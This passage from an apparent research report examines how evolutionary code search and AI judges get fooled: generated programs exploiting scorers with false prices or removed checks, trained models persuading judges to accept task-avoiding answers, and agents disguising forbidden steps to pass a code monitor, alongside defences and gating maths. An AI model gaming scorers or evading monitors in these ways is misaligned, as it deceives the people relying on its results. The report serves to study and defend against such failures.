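| Cloudcast | A plan with false prices | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM (serving language models) | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The scorers for the two mathematical tasks at the bottom check the output themselves. For instance, the Heilbronn scorer rejects a result unless every point is inside the triangle.

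In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, although their code differed. More than a third of all candidates in that run had the exploit's score. Someone comparing the top ten programs would have found that they agreed, but such agreement is weak evidence that a result is real, because programs in an archive may share an ancestor.

Only three of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs ended this way, but researchers usually report the best of many runs. If one run in 40 ends in an exploit that outscores every honest program, the best of 40 runs will be an exploit with probability

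1 − (39/40)^40 ≈ 64%

In the audit, the exploit scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400. It decided the comparison between the systems. The next table gives each system's best score on this task divided by the best score from independent sampling, when both sides spend the same number of tokens:

| System | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 |
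| OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 |

After the audit, AdaEvolve's fivefold advantage disappeared and EvoX moved from last place to first, though the intervals around the three new figures overlap. On Cloudcast, removing one program with false prices reduced EvoX's advantage from 8% to 5%. PRISM would have had the same problem under all three systems, but its logs recorded the share of requests served, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the failures before making any comparisons.

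The audit was part of a broader argument about token use. One candidate from an evolutionary search uses about six times as many tokens as one independent sample, since its prompt includes earlier programs. With equal tokens and no exploits, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 system-task pairs, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Removing the exploit accounted for nearly all of the correction to AdaEvolve's measured advantage on transaction scheduling. Counting tokens instead of candidates lowered the audited advantage only from 3% to 2%.

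These figures depend on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage was 30%. All 118 winning programs they checked on transaction scheduling placed every transaction, but three winners on Cloudcast misstated their prices. The same flawed scorer can therefore go unexploited in one set of runs and produce a false record in another, so a search without exploits is poor evidence that the scorer is sound.

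### Checks on required properties

The most direct defence is to specify what every valid output must satisfy and test for it before scoring. Poudel and colleagues now require an eviction policy that selects individual tokens to return exactly *k* distinct positions, all within the prompt. A candidate that fails is invalid and is kept out of the archive. If it were only given a lower score, a large enough false gain might outweigh the penalty. An invalid program in the archive could also still be used to generate new candidates.

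In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used searches of this kind on ten computer systems problems, with similar conditions. A policy for renting cheap cloud machines was valid only if every job met its deadline. A program for reordering a table could change the order of rows and fields but not add or remove any. One of the systems they tested, ShinkaEvolve, allows only correct programs into its search, whereas OpenEvolve has no built-in check for correctness and depends on the user's scorer.

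Cheng and colleagues consider systems research well suited to automated search partly because correctness is easy to verify, for example by checking that a load balancer schedules all its assigned tasks. The audit's transaction-scheduling task needed the same kind of check, but its scorer lacked one.

Mathematics sometimes provides a check that needs no knowledge of how the program works. In one popular test problem, a program places 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, and its score is the sum of their radii. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square, so

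(r₁ + … + r₂₆)² ≤ 26 (r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 26/π

and the sum of the radii can never exceed about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues recorded scores above ten billion in some of their runs, and discarded everything above 3. A limit like this catches absurd claims. It would miss a program that reached 2.64 by letting its circles overlap slightly, so the scorer also has to measure the distances between the circles.

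Strict validity rules can make a search harder because they give no credit for near misses. A mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study got stuck for this reason while trying to cut every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. The team suggested giving credit for partial solutions, with a high penalty for each missing edge, but the mathematician pointed out that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. Another participant wanted a separate figure for the best score with no violations. Reporting that figure alongside partial credit lets near misses guide the search without anyone mistaking one for a solution, though the invalid programs still take up places in the archive.

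### Checks outside the program's reach

The redefined list shows why a scorer should not rely on the program's own objects for information about themselves. It is safer for the program to write plain numbers to a file and stop. A separate process then reads the file, counts the numbers and calculates the score. The program can still write wrong numbers, but it can't change how the other process counts them.

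For many mathematical problems, the solution is an object that anyone can check afterwards with separate code, even if the program that found it is hard to understand. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used for most of their constructions, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for such an object within a time limit, and the score depends on the best object found. Objects also need to be checked during the search, because each new program tries to improve on the best one so far. If the scorer accepts an invalid object, later programs will start from it.

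Oved and colleagues applied this defence after the fact, by re-executing the programs and counting completed work with their own code. They went through each run in order and re-executed a candidate only if it would beat the best one that had already passed, which took about six re-executions per run instead of 200. They note that none would have been needed if the log had recorded the share of the task each candidate completed.

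Re-execution reduced AdaEvolve's apparent advantage from 406% to 2%. But it did not catch the false Cloudcast prices, because the second run read the same false data as the first. An independent check needs its own copy of the inputs as well as its own code. For Cloudcast, that means looking up each link's price in the original network instead of using the price in the plan.

Logs need the same protection. If the agent's code writes the record that the scorer reads, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, an edit to that code can erase the evidence. The surrounding system could instead record each tool call when it runs the call, so the agent's code would contain no logging marker to remove.

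### Limits on what an edit can change

Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to prevent reward hacking by restricting edits. One way is to have the generator make small changes to a file instead of rewriting all of it. A full rewrite gives the generator more chances to alter input handling, validity checks or logging while pursuing some other goal. Small changes are also easier for a person to read.

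The cache-eviction exploit shows that keeping edits small gives little protection on its own. OpenEvolve was already using search-and-replace edits, and deleting five characters caused the damage. Neither Poudel and colleagues nor Oved and colleagues ran a comparison with whole-file rewrites, so their results give no estimate of how much small edits reduce the rate of exploits.

The location of an edit matters more than its length. OpenEvolve, like AlphaEvolve, uses comments to mark the editable code in a file, and Poudel and colleagues assumed that the rest was locked. But the version they used applied edits anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt did not identify any region as off limits. The long run included at least two edits to supposedly locked code. An early one reduced a data structure from 22 fields to 5, and another, at round 1,264, removed the cut from the selection function.

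Poudel and colleagues propose three repairs. The system should reject any edit outside the markers, which they estimate would take about ten lines of code. The prompt should state the rule, so that the generator wastes fewer attempts. The scorer should check for outputs that have the wrong length or leave everything unchanged, in case an edit gets through anyway. They had only a draft that included the first and third repairs and did not report a run with all three, so the combined effect is unknown. Before a long run, a team that adopts such a tool can submit an edit to locked code to see whether the system rejects it.

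Enforcing a boundary around the editable code does not prevent that code from exploiting the scorer. The first two cache-eviction exploits arose in runs where the selection function was editable, and the redefined list got past an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve could not edit.

### A critique of the scorer before the run

People can also look for loopholes before the search starts. Google DeepMind built this step into the AlphaEvolve interface that the 11 mathematicians used. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and an AI assistant drafts the first program and the evaluation function. The user can then run both in a sandbox and inspect the scores and pictures of the result. A second AI, the critique agent, scans the set-up for patterns that led to reward hacking in earlier experiments. The AlphaEvolve team collected these patterns and put them in the agent's prompt.

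*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes the critique as effective at identifying common exploits before a run, and users found it helpful, but exploits remained common during the searches. One participant said that when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating", and another said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort. A list of known patterns can't include an exploit nobody has seen yet, and the generator may produce one at any point in a run of tens of thousands of programs.

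The study doesn't report how often exploits occurred with and without the critique. All participants had access to the same interface, and the evidence about reward hacking comes from interviews and messages. The researchers, who include the interface's designers, call the evidence for their supporting tools limited. Cheng and colleagues similarly report from experience that a clear, structured problem description, polished with the help of other language models, was crucial to preventing programs from exploiting the evaluator, but they give no figure alongside that claim.

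Short trial runs seem to have provided much of the remaining defence against exploits. Participants often launched an exploratory search, watched where it went, repaired the scorer and started again. On one problem, a participant recorded a series of brief experiments followed by runs of several days. A short search tests the scorer in a fraction of the computing time of a full run. However, the mathematicians had no strict limits on computing time, and a team that pays for each run may stop after fewer attempts.

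Every repair changes the scorer, so scores from before and after it are not comparable. A team that continues an old search needs to rescore the archive first, or the exploits will keep their high ranks. In three of the audited transaction-scheduling runs, the exploit had filled all the top ranks of the archive, and Oved and colleagues dropped those runs from the comparison. Repairs can also introduce faults. One mathematician reported that the assistant, when asked to update one function, sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. People can keep a small set of programs with known correct scores, including past exploits that should fail, and test the scorer on them each time they change it.

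### A second agent that inspects candidates

Checks written in advance cover only the failures that someone foresaw. Vesper, the search system that Ishibashi and colleagues built, adds a reviewer that can in principle recognise new ones. After a candidate program receives its score, a separate AI agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents of later candidates. This check is a gate at line 6 of the loop outlined at the start of this report.

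Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on the problem of packing 26 circles. The generator was a coding agent that could read files, run tests and correct its own work, and each run had a budget of 40 million tokens. They used a stronger and a weaker model as the generator, and the weaker one, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, as the reviewer throughout. In half of the settings, the generator could also query a database of earlier attempts. Candidate numbers and flagged shares are averages over two runs, and the last column gives the best valid score from either run:

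| Generator | Database | Reviewer | Candidates | Flagged | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | on | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | on | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | off | 742 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | on | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | no | off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |
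| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | on | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | yes | off | 90 | – | 2.63598 |

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits and therefore need more checking. In runs without a reviewer, the stronger model's scores included some above ten billion, which are impossible, while the weaker model's highest scores were all plausible. This supports part of their conclusion, but it compares only two models on one task. The flagged share also doubled when the stronger model could read about earlier attempts in a database, but two runs per setting are too few to tell whether the database caused the increase.

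Their paper also says that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results, but the best valid scores do not show this. With the reviewer on, the stronger model's best score was the same in one setting and worse in the other, and the weaker model's was worse in both. Reviewing uses tokens that could generate more candidates, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates with the reviewer on. The weaker model produced only 3% to 8% fewer, so much of its shortfall may be due to chance.

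The exploits did not ruin the searches that had no reviewer. Ishibashi and colleagues' unreviewed runs still reached 2.63599 with the stronger model, despite their warning that a single inflated score can dominate parent selection and make the rest of a search meaningless. The search may have found that packing before the exploits took over, or on an island they had not yet reached. On this task, removing scores above 3 afterwards was enough to recover a good result, but that method requires a known upper limit, which engineers rarely have for a scheduler or a coding agent.

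Ishibashi and colleagues also do not report how many flagged programs were honest or how many exploits the reviewer missed. The 16.6% is therefore the rate at which the reviewer flagged programs, and the true rate of exploits could be higher or lower. A reviewer that reads code can also share the generator's blind spots, particularly when both are the same model. Researchers could measure these errors by mixing known exploits, such as the missing cut and the false network prices, with honest programs of similar length and counting how many of each the reviewer misclassifies. Until they have done so for a given task, a candidate that the reviewer approves still needs the independent checks.

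## Scoring by another AI model

Independent checks need something exact to test, such as the number of tokens a policy keeps or the price of a network link. Much of what a research pipeline produces can't be checked this way. No program can calculate whether a paper's conclusion follows from its experiments, whether code is readable, or whether a change to a model's training is safe in situations nobody has tried. People can judge these things, but too slowly for a loop that produces hundreds of candidates, so developers often use another AI model as the judge.

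In their survey of self-improving systems, Chen and colleagues rank four kinds of scorer from most to least reliable: formal proof checkers, tests and other results of running code, learned judges, and a model's own confidence in its answers. Systems with more reliable scorers have shown stronger self-improvement, though the survey presents this as a pattern in the literature rather than a measured law.

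### How a verdict enters the loop

The simplest judge is a general-purpose language model with written instructions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical answers, used a model instructed to act as an expert US physician. The model received a clinician's question and eight unsigned answers. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked all eight. Other judges compare two answers at a time, or decide whether one answer meets a written criterion.

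Developers can also train a judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had a large model, gpt-oss-120b, score answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller models on about 164,000 of these examples. Some of the small judges learned to give the score immediately. Others, the reasoning judges, first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning, and then practised with a reward of

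1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that was three points off still earned 0.89.

In a search over programs or prompts, the pipeline uses the verdict like any other score, to decide which candidates to keep. In training, the verdict becomes a reward. Liu and colleagues had the model in training write eight answers to each prompt. For a finer scale than whole numbers, they used the judge's expected score, so a judge that put 60% probability on a 7 and 40% on an 8 gave 7.4. The training method then strengthened or weakened each answer according to

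(score − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

If all eight answers to a prompt get the same score, none is above the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A judge can therefore be accurate on average but of little use in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures accuracy and usefulness in training separately.

### Agreement with experts

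Researchers test a judge on items that people have already rated. Chen and colleagues report that judges agreed with people about 80% of the time in the work on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two early evaluations of chat models. For numerical ratings, common measures are the share of exact matches and the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the judge's rating and the expert's.

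A judge model's average error can improve even when the judge stops working. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a 3 for everything. The mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop adopted the rewrite.

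A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose experts rate four codebases 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that always answers 3 has an average error of 0.5. A judge that answers 3, 4, 4 and 5 has an error of 1.0, although it puts the codebases in the right order. Krippendorff's alpha, the measure that Liu and colleagues used, is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It reverses the order, with about 0.13 for the constant judge and 0.42 for the one that is always a point too high.

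The reference ratings also contain errors. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) asked graduate-level language researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers. The two annotators whose labels they kept agreed on 266 pairs, or 66.5%. On those pairs, a panel of older open models matched the human choice 57.1% of the time, while always giving the most common label would have matched 42.1%. Senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 codebases in Wahi's set. A model tuned to match the engineers labelled the other 39, so most of the measured agreement was between two models.

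### Preference for a model's own answers

A judge might rank its own model's answers highly because they are good. To separate quality from bias, Ansari and colleagues held the answer fixed and compared judges:

answer rank bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the answer's own model

Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 real questions from physicians and ranked all the answers, including their own. A model's bias is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other seven models do on average. All eight favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). In simulated conversations with patients, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

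In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) doubt that such results show a preference for *self*. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than its rival, replaced it with an equally wrong answer from another model, and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. On a reading test, for example, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 29%. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the rate for other models' answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance. Most of the models were older and smaller than those in the medical study.

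The wording of the answers may explain part of the difference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed wording by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 and then judge one another's choices. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices half the time, when chance would be one in ten. Yet self-preference was close to zero after Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and strictness and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Awuni and colleagues found similar evidence. Judges gave 6.7 percentage points more support to answers from their own model family than other judges did. Those answers were also easier for the judges to predict, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured effect by 61%.

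A model that judges its own output will tend to pass its own mistakes, whether because it favours its own writing or because it judges poorly, so the cause matters less for a pipeline than for psychology. Using a judge from a different model family removes the advantage of familiar wording, but that judge may still be unable to recognise a wrong answer to a hard question.

Labels naming the author have a separate effect on scores. Chae and colleagues found that judges gave a selection an average of about 4.9 out of 7 when it was labelled "your own" and about 4.5 when it was labelled "another language model", whoever had made it. Ansari and colleagues found that revealing the names of all the models slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.09 places. The two experiments used different labels and tasks, so they don't settle how naming the author affects a judge's scores, but hiding the author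 from the judge avoids any such effect.

### Order and length

Awuni and colleagues showed each pair of answers twice, in both orders. In 55.4% of cases, the judge picked a different winner the second time. Random indecision can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks answer A with probability *p* each time, independently of the order, its two verdicts differ with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. The excess must come from the order itself, and the judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. These were models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so the rate may be lower in current ones. Showing both orders and averaging cancels the effect, but it turns every reversed pair into a tie, and any real difference in quality between those answers is lost too.

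An AI judge can also give an answer a high score because it is long. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers still received high scores when the researchers attached them to unrelated questions. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found no length bias in one of them, Skywork. It warns that choosing a judge by its overall agreement with people can hide such differences between judges. A developer can test a judge for length bias by padding a set of answers without adding content and scoring them again.

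### Optimising against the judge

Even an accurate judge can pass many bad candidates when good ones are rare. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The judge classifies 94.5% of the candidates correctly, but it passes 90 good and 45 bad, so a third of what the pipeline keeps is bad. The next round builds on those candidates, and the generator learns which kinds of bad output the judge accepts. The judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs is then a poor guide to its accuracy on the generator's new ones.

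Liu and colleagues trained models with judges that gave immediate scores. During training, the scores from these judges rose steadily, while those from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, kept falling. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with the reference judge too, but they had learned a type of answer that avoided the task and persuaded the judge that this was appropriate. This happened even though Liu and colleagues had already added a rule against manipulative answers to the judge's prompt.

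The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in the training. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in a creative-writing benchmark scored by GPT-4.1. A second, stronger judge can therefore confirm a false gain. Both GPT-4.1 and the reference judge come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show how well the trick works on other companies' models. The agreement test was little help in predicting the false gain, since the reasoning and non-reasoning judges matched the reference judge almost equally well after training.

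Wahi makes the AI judge an adviser. In his system, a change that fails a mechanical check is rejected even if the judge approves it. He keeps the judge because no mechanical rule can tell whether a new instruction generalises or only fits the training cases. After each rejection, the system allows three attempts, during which the generator has access to the judge's objections. Wahi acknowledges that the generator can therefore learn to satisfy the judge without improving the work. His evidence comes from his own commercial systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases.

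### Models that reward themselves

In self-rewarding training, one model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them, and trains on its own preferences between them. The updated model then writes and grades in the next round. The 2024 paper *Self-Rewarding Language Models* made the method known. The method is attractive because the model might improve at grading as well as writing, so that human ratings would no longer limit progress.

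The grading step has to supply all the new information. If a model *p* trains on random samples of its own text without selecting any, the average change is zero:

Σ p(x) ∇ log p(x) = Σ ∇ p(x) = ∇ 1 = 0

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) uses this result to argue that self-training need not make a model more confident, though in practice it often does. The paper found that repeated self-training changed a model's confidence far more than its knowledge. Selecting training data by the model's own confidence made overconfidence worse, although that test used a single random seed. A benchmark that counts correct answers would miss this damage, because the model can give the same answers while becoming more confident in the wrong ones.

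Chen and colleagues survey related findings. In one study, rewards tied to a model's confidence gave too much credit to confident mistakes, so training reinforced the errors the model was least likely to question. In another, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but progress resumed after a single outside check in the third round.

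*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) is more hopeful, offering mathematical guarantees for iterated training of this kind, provided its assumptions hold. The survey concludes that fully closed loops degrade, but that practical systems don't have to be fully closed. Nobody has yet established how much outside checking is enough.

### Two judges with the same blind spot

Adding a second judge seems an obvious remedy. Suppose each of two judges misses 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss the same defect 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the share that gets past both is

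p² + ρ p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045 = 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Defects missed by both judges |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second judge catches fewer than half of the defects the first missed. Someone who assumes independence would expect 10 in 1,000 defects to get past both judges, but 55 would.

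Models that learned from similar text, or from one another's outputs, are likely to share some blind spots. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that panels, reversed orders and reports of agreement between judges address differences between judges but not the biases they share. For example, AI judges' ratings of an answer's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Judges with this shared bias would agree with one another on a panel and still differ from human raters.

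Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. This should make the judges' errors less correlated, but it is unknown by how much. A team can measure the correlation by planting known defects and counting how often both judges miss the same one. The same calculation applies when one AI agent inspects another's winning programs or reviews changes to its code.

### Two research questions without a fixed score

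Research is hard for an AI judge to score, because a paper can contain correct code and accurate numbers and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, whose answers the agents could not find online. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the results.

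Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 for six days with $3,000 of API credit and separate funds for computing. The agents did all the engineering, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to failing machines, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that went beyond the evidence, and writing that was hard to follow.

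An AI reviewer had pointed out many of the same faults as the experts. The agents could send drafts to three outside reviewing tools and to a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. One expert complained that the character traits in the first paper looked hand-picked, and the AI reviewer had also used the word "hand-picked". The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds.

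The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither went back to try a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their API credit unspent. The reviews listed serious faults among many small ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They also relied too heavily on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. A correct verdict does little good in a loop if the generator can answer the criticism with superficial changes and continue as before.

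It is also uncertain how good the reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Its usual verdict was "weak reject", milder than the experts' view. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw similar failures. But the study covers only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

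### Ten alignment failures with a fixed score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, reported much better results on problems that already had benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they had agents devise training methods to correct ten faults in small open models: sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), obeying jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deception, hallucination, social bias, violating privacy, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

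For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. Some benchmarks used exact rules, and others used a learned judge. The score for each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

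A rise from 60% to 70% therefore counts as 25%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when the shares are uneven. For example, shares of 25%, 25% and 1% have an ordinary average of 17% but a geometric mean of about 8.5%. A method failed outright if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

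The top method for each fault also improved the model on a held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on larger models and improved almost all the results in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours working on ideas for seven of the faults and submitted 30. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not see a score and try again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that the agents' figure also includes some luck, because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and they don't treat the result as a direct contest. It shows that many attempts with feedback can beat a few expert proposals without any. Testing whether the agents are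 better researchers would require giving people the same scorer and the same number of attempts.

AI models also checked for cheating. An Opus 4.8 monitor read each method's code before it ran, and after the runs another process searched the agents' records and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Other flagged methods imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the monitor. None of the flagged methods was among the reported winners. However, the agents and the monitor were the same model, and the study gives no independent count of what the monitors missed.

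In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent had optimised against Petri itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

### Whether AI can be trusted to evaluate AI research

The case for trust begins with the kind of task that Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose, where a fault has several good benchmarks. The decision then rests on the measured result, which people can confirm on held-out tests. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, goes further. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he thinks that models are becoming better aligned with each generation and that people need not solve the alignment of superhuman AI themselves. They could instead build a model that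 is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Supporters also argue that human safety researchers will not keep pace alone if AI speeds up the rest of AI development.

Kirgis and colleagues provide some evidence that criticism may be easier than research, since the AI reviewer identified faults that the agents could not repair. They note that a reliable reviewer could lead to quick progress, because developers could train agents on its verdicts. Such training would also put the reviewer under the pressure that caused the judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment to fail.

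Sceptics say the most important questions have no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Much of the work is imprecise and hard to supervise, so it may contain systematic errors that both people and agents overlook. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system, which is worse than knowing they have no solution. In the Transformer article, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says models may hide such errors because training can penalise them for pointing out problems in their own work. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute doubts that good behaviour in today's limited roles is strong evidence of how more capable and independent systems will behave.

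The two sides disagree less about measurable faults than about open-ended research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite the argument by Bowkis and colleagues and limit their own claims to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. The remaining dispute is over whether AI reviewers can tell sound research from unsound research when no score exists, and the most direct evidence so far is unfavourable. SoundnessBench, a test described in the survey by Chen and colleagues, contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions, with human reviewers' ratings of their soundness. Twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals' soundness, and the test's creators concluded that such models are not yet reliable enough to be the only first check on a proposal.

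## Deciding which changes are kept, and undoing the bad ones

Tests and AI judges both make mistakes, but the gate still has to keep or reject each change based on their scores, and every later round builds on the changes it keeps.

### What a gate lets through

A gate works as a classifier, which can wrongly reject a real improvement or wrongly accept a change that improves nothing. Like an accurate AI judge, it can pass many bad candidates when good ones are rare. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 proposals are real improvements, and that the gate passes 90% of these and 5% of the rest:

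improvements accepted: 0.90 × 50 = 45

other changes accepted: 0.05 × 950 = 47.5

Just under half of what the gate accepts is an improvement. If π is the share of proposals that are improvements, *t* the share of improvements that pass and *f* the share of other changes that pass, then the share of accepted changes that are improvements is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table changes one number at a time.

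| Change to the example | Share of accepted changes that are improvements |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| The gate passes every improvement | 51% |
| The gate passes only 1% of the other changes | 83% |
| 20% of proposals are improvements | 82% |

A strict gate is usually the better choice, even if it rejects some good changes. Catching the last few improvements barely helps, because the other changes outnumber improvements by 19 to 1. At that ratio, 1,000 proposed changes include 50 improvements. A gate that passes 60% of the improvements and 1% of the other changes rejects 20 improvements, compared with 5 for a gate that passes 90% of them, but 76% of the changes it accepts are improvements.

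A 5% share of good proposals is realistic, since it is close to the lowest share Hu and Tang found in their loops. The share will tend to fall as a pipeline uses up the easy improvements, so a growing proportion of the changes a gate accepts can be useless even if its error rates stay constant.

### How harm accumulates

Most useless changes do no damage. Suppose that 20 of the 950 would cause harm, and that the gate passes 5% of those as well. One harmful change then gets through among about 92 accepted ones, or roughly 1%. If each acceptance carries this risk independently, the chance that none of *n* accepted changes is harmful is 0.99^n:

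| Accepted changes | Chance that none is harmful |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

To keep a 90% chance of no harmful change after 100 acceptances, a team would have to reduce the risk per acceptance to about 0.1%. This estimate is only a rough guide, because accepted changes affect one another. A change that weakens a test makes the next harmful change more likely to pass, while a later edit may happen to repair an earlier fault.

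Some losses are too small for a gate to detect one at a time. Suppose a gate allows a safety score to fall by up to half a point, because scores are noisy, and 40 changes each lower it by 0.4 points. Every change passes, and the safety score ends up 16 points lower. This gradual movement away from a system's intended behaviour is called drift. Comparing each version with the original, as well as with its predecessor, would have shown a two-point loss after five changes.

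### Sorting changes by risk

A pipeline can approve low-risk changes automatically and send the rest to a person, provided there is a reliable way to tell which changes are low-risk.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) sorts changes to a safety policy by their direction. Soni's system runs AI agents and controls which actions they may take. It can propose changes only to its policy rules, which include the risk score at which it notifies a person and the categories of action it blocks. No proposal can alter the checking pipeline, because the proposal format has no terms for it.

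The pipeline replays past cases and a set of attacks under the proposed policy, and calculates whether the change makes the policy stricter or looser. Stricter rules that pass the tests take effect automatically, while looser ones always need a person to merge them. The pipeline also closes a proposal if its predicted effect doesn't match the measured one. In the demonstration, the system lowered its notification threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, so it would alert people sooner.

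Stricter rules can also do damage, because they could accumulate until the system refuses work it should do. Replaying past cases protects against this only if those cases include that work.

For changes that affect an agent's abilities, Soni uses a separate gate with five rules:

- A change must bring a strict gain in verified performance and pass an adversarial test.
- The system cannot edit the criteria for acceptance.
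- People can reverse every adopted change in one step.
- The acceptance tests must not all be old ones.
- The decision depends on correct answers, not on the model's stated confidence.

A checking program confirmed these rules for all 72 input combinations in a simplified model of the gate. Soni then removed the rules one at a time, and the checker detected all five broken versions, which shows that it does not simply pass every gate.

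A team can estimate its own gate's error rate in a similar way, by submitting changes it knows are harmful. The set has to be fairly large, because a gate that misses 5% of harmful changes would still catch all 20 in a set of 20 about 36% of the time.
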